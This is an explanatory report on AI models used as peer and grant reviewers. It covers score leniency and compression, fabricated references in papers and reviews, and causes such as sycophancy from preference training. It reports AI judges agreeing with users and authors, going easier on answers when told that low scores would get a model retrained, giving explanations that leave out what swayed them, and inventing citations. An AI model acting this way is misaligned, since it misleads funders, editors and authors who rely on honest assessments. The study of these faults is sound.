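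Akella and colleagues reduced scoring errors in two of their models by giving them explicit guidance on scoring and letting them reason for longer. The average error fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points with one model and from 2.8 to 1.8 with the other, and it fell most on weak papers. Because they made both changes at once, the effect of the guidance alone is unknown.

Leniency also depends on the model. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three commercial models review 300 ICLR 2026 papers, split equally among oral presentations, posters and rejected papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave consistently higher scores than human reviewers did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the human scores for posters and rejected papers, but were harsher on the oral presentations, the papers the conference valued most. All three models distinguished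 accepted papers from rejected ones, but none reproduced the human distinction between orals and posters.

Studies also differ in how they measure agreement, and some measures favor a model that gives middling scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers better than they agreed with one another, at 0.882 against 0.835, where 1 means identical scores. The measure uses the distance between one reviewer's score and the average of the others. Individual reviewers' scores vary widely around that average, so a model could do well by giving every paper a middling score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than that, scoring a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 71% of the time, but the agreement figure alone could not have shown this.

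### What a narrow range of scores does

Researchers use the term score compression for a reviewer scoring good and bad work within a small part of the scale. Suppose that human reviewers give five proposals 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and an AI reviewer gives the same five 6.1, 6.3, 6.4, 6.7 and 6.9. The AI reviewer ranks them in the same order as the humans, but with a pass mark of 6 it approves all five, while the humans approve two. With a pass mark of 7, it rejects all five. Its verdicts would match the humans' only with a pass mark near 6.5. An auditor would diagnose rubber-stamping if the pass mark were 6 and blanket rejection if it were 7, although the AI reviewer's scores were the same.

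In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), GPT-4o reviewed 540 papers from ICLR 2025. Its scores averaged between 6 and 7 almost regardless of how human reviewers had rated the paper. On ICLR's form that year, any score above 5 favoured acceptance, so the model leaned towards accepting nearly everything. Its scores exceeded the human scores most for the weakest papers, as one would expect from a reviewer that gives about 6.5 whatever the paper's quality.

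A coarser scale makes the problem worse. The ICLR 2027 form runs only from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo had twenty models released in 2026 review a sample of 24 submissions, and they gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. Human reviewers of the same papers did so in 60 of 72. The line between rejection and acceptance falls between 2 and 3, so a model that avoids both ends of the scale can give nearly every paper the same verdict even if it leans only slightly to one side. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers a 2. Both also gave low ratings to most papers that had won awards at leading conferences. Of 20 such papers that each model had not recognised, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 16 a 1 or 2, and Astra gave 18 a 1 or 2.

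The two models' percentile estimates carried information about paper quality that their ratings missed. Guo also asked the models for each paper's percentile rank among all submissions, and tested the answers on 40 papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the models' ratings identified the accepted one no better than chance. The percentiles ranked the accepted paper higher 66% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 72% with Astra.

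### One model line, two opposite faults

Guo's main result is that later versions of the same product rated papers much less favourably. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, gave 82% of the sample a favourable rating of 3 or 4. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 12%, and 31% of the human reviews were favourable. Because the sample was small and balanced between low-, middle- and high-rated papers, a further test used 183 randomly drawn submissions and a preregistered criterion for success. Opus 4.6 favoured 62% of them and Opus 5.5 favoured 10%. The gap was similar between two of Google's models on 60 papers, of which Gemini 3.8 Flash favoured 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 15%. No paper fared better with the later version in either pair.

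Of all initial human reviews at the conference, 24% gave a 3 or a 4. By that standard, Opus 4.6 was far too lenient and Opus 5.5 was too harsh. But the two versions largely agreed about which papers were better. On another 57 submissions, their percentiles correlated at 0.73, even though their shares of favourable ratings differed by 44 percentage points.

Telling the models the acceptance rate did not help. When the prompt said that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that roughly the top 30% should receive a 3 or 4, Opus 5.5 still gave those scores to 12% of papers, while Opus 4.6's share rose to 92%. This may be partly because a model that reads one paper at a time can't compare it with the other submissions. Ranking the papers made the two versions agree more often. When Guo counted the top 30% by each version's own percentiles as favourable, they agreed on about 46 of 56 papers,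 compared with 32 using the raw ratings, but the new verdicts were no closer to the human ones.

Opus 5.5 may be stricter than Opus 4.6 partly because it finds more weaknesses. Guo removed all scores from both models' reviews, rewrote the reviews in neutral language and counted the weaknesses. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these against the papers and judged that the text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. The checker is itself a language model, but if its judgments are right, Opus 5.5 found about twice as many genuine weaknesses, and some of the papers it rejected may have deserved rejection.

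Human scores can't settle that question, and neither can the conference's decisions, which Guo plans to compare with the ratings after 16 December 2026. But the drift between versions explains why studies only months apart can contradict each other. It also means a funder can't keep the same pass mark when a supplier updates the model.

Even a single model version can seem lenient on one set of papers and not on another. Opus 4.6 was very lenient with the 2027 submissions, but its scores were close to the human ones in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study of 2026 papers. Guo found the same contrast, with Opus 4.6 giving favourable ratings to only 28% of a set of 2026 papers that it did not claim to recognise. All five models that reviewed both sets ranked the 2027 papers somewhat higher. Because Opus 4.6 starts to approve papers at a low percentile, that modest shift was enough to put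 most of the 2027 papers above its approval threshold.

### Assistants and chairs

Outside experiments, a person usually controls the score in an AI-assisted review. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and used word frequencies to estimate which reviews were written with a model's help. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored papers about a quarter of a point higher than human reviews of the same papers. The gap was 0.4 to 0.5 points for the weakest papers, and there was no gap for good ones. Reviews that GPT-4o wrote alone gave scores at least 1.6 points higher than the human scores. People who use a model therefore seem either to correct most of its leniency or to choose the score themselves and use the model only for the prose.

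The pattern reverses with chairs, whose summaries and recommendations are known as meta-reviews. Among ICLR papers with similar scores, those with AI-assisted meta-reviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance, equivalent to raising a 50% chance to 55%. The models may not have made the chairs more lenient. As Sharma and colleagues point out, chairs may use a model to summarize acceptances, which is easy, and write rejections themselves, and lenient chairs may be more likely to use AI.

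When GPT-4o wrote the meta-reviews alone, it was much harsher than the chairs. Given the reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting 44 (19.1%), while ICLR had accepted 107 (46.5%), including all 44 of those. So the model that scored weak papers too high as a reviewer turned down 63 of the 107 successful papers as a chair. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it took the labels on the scale literally. The form calls an 8 "accept", but people at the conference know that an 8 is a very good score and that papers with lower scores often get in. A model that lacked this knowledge might well give high scores to papers it recommended as a reviewer, and require equally high scores from other reviewers before recommending acceptance as a chair.

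### Many objections, little sense of proportion

The AAAI pilot can't show whether its system was lenient, because the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Biswas and colleagues did collect 5,834 survey responses rating AI and human reviews on nine criteria, each on a scale from −2 to +2. The AI reviews scored higher on six, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. On the other three, respondents found the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Participation was voluntary, and authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did.

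Of the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. A reviewer like this could be too harsh about details and too lenient about the main point in the same review. In the falls study, it might list a dozen faults in the questionnaire and budget but never mention the comparison group.

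Even when models find the same fault, they may disagree about how much it matters. Guo describes a paper that won an outstanding-paper award at ICML 2026 but whose abstract did not match a later section. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 all noticed the discrepancy, but they gave the paper two 4s, a 3 and a 2.

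## What do fabricated references look like, and how common are they?

An AI reviewer whose scores are about right may still support them with false evidence. People use the phrase "hallucinated citation" for several faults, and an auditor has to look for each in a different place. A reviewer may cite a work that does not exist, cite a real work for something it does not say, or claim that the proposal contains a passage it lacks or omits something it includes. It may also pass a proposal without noticing that the author's own references are fabricated.

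### Citing a work that does not exist

A reviewer of the falls study could use an invented paper to argue for either verdict:

> *For:* Single-group designs are standard in this field (Harlow and Venn, 2019), so a comparison group is unnecessary. I recommend funding the study.
>
> *Against:* Ostrander and Pell (2021) have already tested such an app on 400 people over 75, so the study would add nothing new. I recommend rejecting it.

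Neither paper exists. The favourable review uses a false precedent to dismiss a sound objection, and the unfavourable one uses an invented trial to make the study look unoriginal. The team would struggle to rebut the invented trial, because an unsuccessful search can't quite prove that a paper doesn't exist, and the funder may assume that the reviewer knows the literature better than the applicant.

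Something similar seems to have happened to Robin Bauwens, a management researcher at Tilburg University. According to Times Higher Education's *‘ChatGPT-generated reading list’ sparks AI peer review debate* (2023), a journal reviewer rejected his paper and suggested he read several literature reviews by Dutch academics. Bauwens was baffled that he had never heard of four reviews in his own field. He said he had used GPT-2, an early language model, to confirm they were fakes. This is weak evidence because GPT-2 could not look papers up. A failed search of library databases would have been stronger evidence. Bauwens also thought the reviewer had read his paper, so a fabricated reference need not mean that the rest of a review is worthless.

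### Citing a real work for something it does not say

Suppose a real trial found that supervised balance classes prevented falls but exercise videos at home did not. A favourable review might cite it as proof that people can train effectively at home, and an unfavourable one as proof that balance training doesn't work. The title, authors and year would all be correct, so a database search would not reveal the error. Someone would have to open the paper and compare it with the claim.

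Real citations that don't support the claims attached to them may well be more common than invented ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as more prevalent than invented titles and harder to detect, but doesn't measure how much more prevalent they are. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, calls AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete the "bigger and more important problem" in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

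### Misdescribing the proposal

A reviewer can also invent evidence about the proposal itself. It might complain that the falls team never explains how it will count falls, when page 5 describes a daily diary. Or it might praise "the randomised comparison group", which the plan doesn't have.

*HalluPeer* (2026) presents test cases for this fault and counts a claim in a review as hallucinated if the submitted paper contradicts it or does not support it. The researchers made the test cases by inserting false claims into human-written reviews, so they can show whether a detector works, but not how often AI reviewers make such claims unprompted.

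The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes an apparent case from ICLR 2026. Researchers withdrew a paper on fine-tuning in protest, saying that reviewers had used AI tools and had faulted them for leaving out experiments that were in the text. This is only their account, but anyone with the paper and the reviews could check it. An auditor with a full deliberation record can likewise check a reviewer's claims against the source. Checking whether a cited passage exists takes one search of the file, but checking an alleged omission may require reading all of it, including the appendices.

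### Passing a proposal with fabricated references

Say that the falls application cites a pilot study, "Marsh and Okoye (2022)", in which a similar app cut falls by 40%. The study is invented, and the AI reviewer writes:

> The proposal builds on strong earlier results. Score: 8.

Fabricated references usually help a proposal, since authors cite work that supports their case. A reviewer can also judge a proposal too harshly by mistaking a real reference for a fake. An automated checker at ICLR made this mistake with cited papers whose titles the authors had translated into English.

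People also disagree about how serious a fabricated reference is. In a commentary described by Retraction Watch, former medical journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argue for retracting any published paper that contains one. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led an audit of such papers, would retract a paper only when the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and would correct the rest. By his standard, the invented pilot study would be serious if the team had used its 40% figure to decide how many volunteers it needed, and less serious if it were one of ten works cited in a background paragraph.

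AI reviewers often miss false citations. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers planted errors in 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 on machine learning, including 45 citation errors in each field. These errors misrepresented real papers, for example by misquoting a number, crediting a paper with the wrong method or reversing its conclusion. Some models received only a one-sentence request for a referee's report, probably close to what a hurried person would type into a chatbot. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 22% of the citation errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4%. The researchers' own system, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 47%, and no other system exceeded 27%.

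The results for machine learning were better. Three systems with long, detailed instructions caught between 58% and 60% of the citation errors, and the researchers' own system caught 53%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models have better knowledge of that literature. If they are right, an AI reviewer's ability to spot a false citation depends heavily on how much has been written about the field, and AI reviewers might do worse in a small clinical specialty than in either of these fields.

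The organisers of Agents4Science, a conference with AI authors and AI reviewers, built a separate tool to check references instead of relying on the reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the tool flagged at least one reference in about 56% of submissions. It flagged references it could not match, so some of them may have been real.

Human reviewers seldom check references thoroughly. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 reviewers said they did not do so, and 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. The 12 reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) generally thought citations less critical than other parts of a paper and checked only some of them. Both samples are small, but the number of fabricated references in published papers suggests that these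 reviewers are not unusual.

### A hundred fabricated references from NeurIPS

The most detailed description of such references comes from Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. It published 100 citations that its staff had judged to be hallucinated, from 53 papers, or about 1% of those accepted. Each paper had gone through three to five expert reviewers. Ansari gave every citation a primary category for its most obvious fault and a secondary one for a further fault:

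| Category | What is wrong | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Authors, title, venue and identifiers are all invented | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented details are mixed | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working link or identifier leads to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Template text remains | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | An invented title suits the subject | 1 | 63 |

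Some of these references should have been easy to spot. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Another cited a real paper on testing models' reasoning, but left out two of its authors, added a researcher who had not worked on it, and named the wrong conference and year. Errors like these are harder to spot because a specialist might recognise the title and not check the other details.

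Ansari argues that the fabrications got through because each combined several faults. A hurried reader might check whether the title suits the topic, the link works, or the names are familiar, and a fabricated reference can pass all of these checks. Suppose "Harlow and Venn" came with a sensible title, the name of a real geriatrics journal, and an identifier that opened a real article on hip fractures. Each would look fine by itself, so the reader would discover the problem only by checking whether the details all belonged to the same work.

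The explanation is plausible, but Ansari's main evidence for it is weaker than it looks. He reports that 100% of the citations had compound faults and calls this a critical finding, but his procedure assigned two categories to every citation, so no other result was possible. The categories also overlap. In 50 of the 66 total fabrications, the second fault is an invented title that suits the subject, but a model that invents a reference for a finance paper will naturally give it a title about finance. Ansari also classes some references with real identifiers as total fabrications, which by definition should have invented ones.

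He coded all the citations alone, from a list that contained only what GPTZero's tool had flagged. Still, he found identifier hijacking in 33 of the 100 references. Even if he misjudged several of them, a check that tests only whether links work would miss many fakes.

Of the 53 papers, 49 had only one or two fabricated references. Ansari takes this as a sign that most authors had used AI sparingly, but a paper with one fabricated reference might also contain 40 real ones that a model suggested.

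Hallucinated citations also appear at AI conferences other than NeurIPS. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all the papers from three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one hallucinated citation. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

### Two audits of published papers and preprints

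Zhao and colleagues attempted the broadest count, covering 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

They first searched for each reference's title in an index of scholarly works and found 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic references, such as news stories, and to fix titles that the software had extracted badly. After another search, 1.54% remained unmatched, and they looked for those in Google Scholar.

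Some real works still failed to match, as they had before language models came into use. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier rate of unmatched references as a baseline, and counted only the rise above it as hallucinated. If 0.5% of references had failed to match in 2021 and 0.8% did so now, the estimate would be 0.3%. These are their results for August 2025:

| Archive | Share of references hallucinated | Estimated number that month |
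|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references for the whole of 2025 is less exact than it looks. It assumes that the trends continued until December, and nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, for which only a sample was available.

The method also can't show that any particular reference is fabricated. It assumes that the baseline stayed level, but unmatched references could have increased for other reasons, such as slower database indexing of new works. The increase was larger in fields where authors appeared to use language models more, and in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. Slower indexing would not easily explain that pattern, so language models probably account for much of the increase.

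Topaz's team published a much lower count in The Lancet. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that the team began with 126 million references in open-access PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and could verify 97.1 million of them. For each of these, software looked up the reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the details in the citing paper. If the two did not match and further filters did not explain the difference, the software searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and as a real work with the wrong identifier if it appeared in any.

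This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one paper about urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. The team found that these fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

The two audits give very different rates for PubMed Central. The Lancet figures work out to about one fabricated reference in 24,000, or 0.004%, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27%. Part of the gap arises because the Lancet total includes 2023, when fabrication was still rare. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* gives the Lancet audit's rate for the end of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 verified references per paper, that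 is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the Lancet audit handled identifiers. According to *Practical Neurology*, the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could be counted only if it carried another paper's. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), a later study by the same team, describes the fabricated references the audit found as nonexistent titles with identifiers that lead to unrelated papers. The audit therefore covered what Ansari calls identifier hijacking and left out most other fabrications.

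The audits also have different sources of error. The Lancet team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be real. It did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed. Zhao and colleagues include fabrications without identifiers, but anything else that raised the number of unmatched titles would inflate their estimate. The Lancet figure is best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as a rough estimate of the total. Neither audit counts references that pair a real title with the wrong authors or year, or real works that don't support the claim they are cited for.

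Review before publication removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI tool had inserted a fake citation into one of his papers, and that the citation passed several rounds of peer review before an editor caught it.

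### Fabricated references inside reviews

All these figures concern manuscripts. No one appears to have published a count of fabricated references in the reviews of an entire conference, journal or funder. In a small check by the AAAI organisers, Biswas and colleagues ran 100 randomly chosen AI reviews through GPTZero's citation checker. A sample of that size can reveal a common fault, but even if none of the 100 reviews contained a fabricated reference, as many as 3% of AAAI's AI reviews, or nearly 700, could still have had one.

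Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in other settings in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that models supplied on request were hallucinated. These rates can't be used to work out how many AI reviews contain fabricated references, because many reviews cite nothing beyond the paper under review and some AI reviewers can search for literature.

While reviewing for ICLR 2026 was still under way, the organisers announced that reviewers were responsible for everything they posted, whether or not a model had written it, and that very poor reviews with false claims or hallucinated references violated the conference's code of ethics. Reviewers who posted such reviews could have their own submissions rejected. The organisers told authors who had received one to send a confidential message with the evidence to the area chairs and senior area chairs, who oversee the reviewing.

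ICLR later handled reviews differently from papers. According to its retrospective, it alerted area chairs to a review only if two detectors of AI-written text had both classed it as entirely AI-generated. This check would miss a fabricated reference in a review written mostly by a person. Reviewers whom the chairs repeatedly flag for low quality will lose their place in the reviewer pool.

ICLR checked references directly only in the submissions. Software compared them with bibliographic databases and a web search. It raised many false alarms, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and allowed the authors to appeal. They rejected 779 submissions for violations of all kinds, but do not report how many were for references, how many authors complained about fabricated references in reviews, or whether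 any reviewer had a paper rejected because of one.

The conference makes its reviews public, so other researchers could still try to count the fabricated references in them. This would be harder than counting them in papers, because a reviewer may write only "Smith et al., 2021", with no title to search for.

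## Why do these faults arise when a model is asked to judge?

Most AI reviewers are general-purpose models trained to be helpful assistants, so some of their faults may come from that training. Others seem to come from the reviewing task, such as the wording of the question or a request for references on the review form. Some of these explanations are conjecture. Researchers have tested the others in experiments, but only a few of those experiments used whole papers or proposals.

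### How preference training can reward agreement

In preference training, developers adjust a language model until its answers score well with a reward model, which predicts raters' choices. If raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and the language model learns to agree with the user more often.

The original evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. People had already compared the answers in each pair for the AI company Anthropic, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which one they preferred. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance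 of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

The same researchers also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures are a kind of worst case, because the researchers had picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts.

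Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when a small bias in the raters becomes a large one in the model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the results so they add to 1. The rewards come from the raters' choices. If raters prefer one answer to another with probability P, the standard method sets the first answer's reward minus the second's to ln(P/(1 − P)).

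Suppose that before preference training, a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, so the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5, and the model now agrees 39% of the time. With β at 5, training multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model agrees 76% of the time, even though the raters' preference is just as mild. If raters had instead preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, training with β at 5 would have cut agreement to about 5%.

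The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If that was only 1% of the time, the strong version would raise it to just 7%. Preference training should therefore do the most harm where the model was already unsure.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This result almost follows from the method, since selecting for a reward that favours agreement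 tends to produce agreement, but it could have failed because the researchers had measured the rewards on a different model's answers.

Experiments support preference training as a cause of sycophancy, but the evidence is mixed. On most of the prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher. Sharma and colleagues found that selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, but that two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute.

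It is less clear why raters would favour agreement. They may find a supportive answer kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, and that models trained on such ratings will be more sycophantic. They have not tested this.

Applying these findings about assistants to reviewers requires a further inference. In their closest experiment to reviewing, Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to have written or to like the text, and more negative when the user disliked it. But those models date from 2023, and in a formal review the user is normally an editor or a funder, while the author is a third party whose words appear in the file.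 When confident replies raised the scores in Wang and colleagues' study, the models may have been deferring to authors as they had learned to defer to users. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing a reviewer's reaction to such replies before and after preference training.

### The wording of the question

A model can also contradict itself when nobody has expressed a wish for a particular verdict. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge short texts and asked each question in two opposite forms, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?". A consistent judge would answer yes to one and no to the other. The most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, contradicted itself in 5.7% of cases on average. The least consistent, a very small Llama model, did so in 66%, more than the 50% expected from coin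 tosses. The researchers could switch off randomness only in the models that allow it, so part of GPT-5-mini's figure may be due to chance.

Meta's Llama models leaned slightly towards answering yes, and OpenAI's models leaned slightly towards no. A lean towards no pushes a reviewer towards rejection if a funder asks "Is the design of the falls study sound?", but towards approval if the funder asks "Is the design flawed?" This is another reason a lenient verdict on its own is poor evidence of sycophancy.

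Larger models did better than smaller ones in that experiment, but newer models are not clearly less prone to such biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of how often AI judges change their verdicts when the prompt is altered. Beyond the changes expected by chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0% of its verdicts and GPT-4o changed 8.7%. The median for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was 9.7%.

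Telling a model what will follow from its verdict can also affect the verdict. *Context Over Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models judged 1,520 answers, ranging from safe to plainly harmful, under instructions that differed by one sentence. Over 18,240 judgments, the models were more lenient when told that low scores would lead to the model that wrote the answers being retrained. Telling a grant reviewer model that the team will have to close without the money might have the same effect, though the experiment did not involve grants.

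The judges' written reasoning did not acknowledge the sentence about consequences. Judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) chose between two answers, one labelled as an expert's and the other as of unknown origin. Swapping the labels changed how often they chose the first answer by 18 percentage points, but their explanations almost never mentioned the labels. An auditor therefore can't rule out an influence just because a review doesn't mention it.

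### A penalty for caution

The best evidence on confident language comes from *Style over Substance?*, which took 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote every paper twice, once with confident wording and once with cautious wording, under instructions to leave the scientific content alone. Six models then reviewed each version separately on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers counted any score above 4.5 as an acceptance. The figures are shares of the 504 papers:

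| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

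Every model favoured the confident version, by ratios from 1.3:1 to 7:1. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed a decision, but only because they scored nearly all papers far above the pass mark.

Some decisions would have changed anyway, because a model's score varies from one reading to the next. A second pair of rewrites shows roughly how many. These imitated the English of native and non-native writers, without adding grammatical errors, and had little effect on the scores. For 7.5% of papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the native version, and for 8.5% it accepted only the non-native version. Chance changes should balance like this, so the gap between 21.0% and 2.8% is very unlikely to be due to chance. With Gemini the gap is much smaller.

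The differences in average score were modest, for example 4.6 against 4.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6.1 against 5.3 with GLM. Sonnet's average was almost exactly at the pass mark, which helps explain why 0.4 points changed so many decisions.

The models mostly penalised caution. Compared with the original papers, the cautious versions scored significantly lower with all six models, but the confident versions scored significantly higher with only two. The researchers also edited the wording sentence by sentence and tested the results on three of the models. Adding hedges, such as "may" and "appears to", to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. Removing emphatic words significantly affected the scores from only one, and adding them to the cautious versions did not reliably raise scores.

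This may explain why Wang and colleagues found that bolder claims slightly lowered scores. Published papers are already fairly confident. The originals in *Style over Substance?* had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones, so sounding bolder can raise a score only a little, while heavy hedging can lower it a good deal.

A hedge can also change the content. "The app may prevent falls" is a weaker claim than "The app prevents falls", and a reviewer could reasonably give it less credit. On the researchers' automatic check of factual consistency, where 1 is best, the cautious versions scored 0.895 and the confident versions 0.965. Removing the hedging and emphatic expressions raised the cautious versions' score to 0.935. The meaning therefore seems to have mostly survived, but a small part of the penalty may have been deserved.

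Experiments thus show that wording changes the scores, but the reason is still conjecture. The models may have learned from their training text that good papers are written confidently, or from raters that confident answers get higher rewards. Neither would be sycophancy in the strict sense, since writing confidently is not the same as telling the reviewer what to conclude.

### Filling gaps

The falls study's main flaw is that its application describes no comparison group. No sentence in the application is false, so a reviewer has to notice the omission. A model might instead fill the gap by writing that the team "will compare users with similar patients", because studies of this kind usually do.

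The wording of a review form can encourage these faults. For example, the question "How well does the comparison group support the conclusions?" assumes that there is a comparison group. *FramingQA* (2026) tests models on questions with built-in assumptions and reports that they give inconsistent answers about the same fact when the wording changes, even though the evidence stays the same. It attributes this to models reasoning from the false assumption in the question, which is different from giving in to someone who objects to their answer.

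*FramingQA* concerns factual questions, so it shows only that the mechanism exists. The idea that AI reviewers approve incomplete proposals because they fill the gaps is still a conjecture. One argument for it is that models are first trained to continue text plausibly, and the plausible continuation of a competent-looking proposal is a competent design. But a reviewer might simply miss the gap, without assuming anything about what belongs there. A funder could test the explanation by replacing the question with a neutral one ("What, if anything, will the team compare the results with?") and counting how many more reviewers object.

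### Why models invent references

The best-known explanation of fabrication is a mathematical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of whom work at OpenAI. The argument has two parts, one for each main stage of training.

In the first stage of training, the model learns from a large body of text. To produce only true statements, it would have to tell them from false ones, which it can do where there is a pattern to learn. The format of a reference follows a pattern that appears in millions of examples, so models almost always get it right. But a model can't use a pattern to work out whether an obscure paper on balance training appeared in 2017 or 2019, or whether its first author was Harlow or Hartley. If the model has rarely or never seen the paper, the true version and several false ones look equally likely, so it will sometimes produce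 a false one in perfect format.

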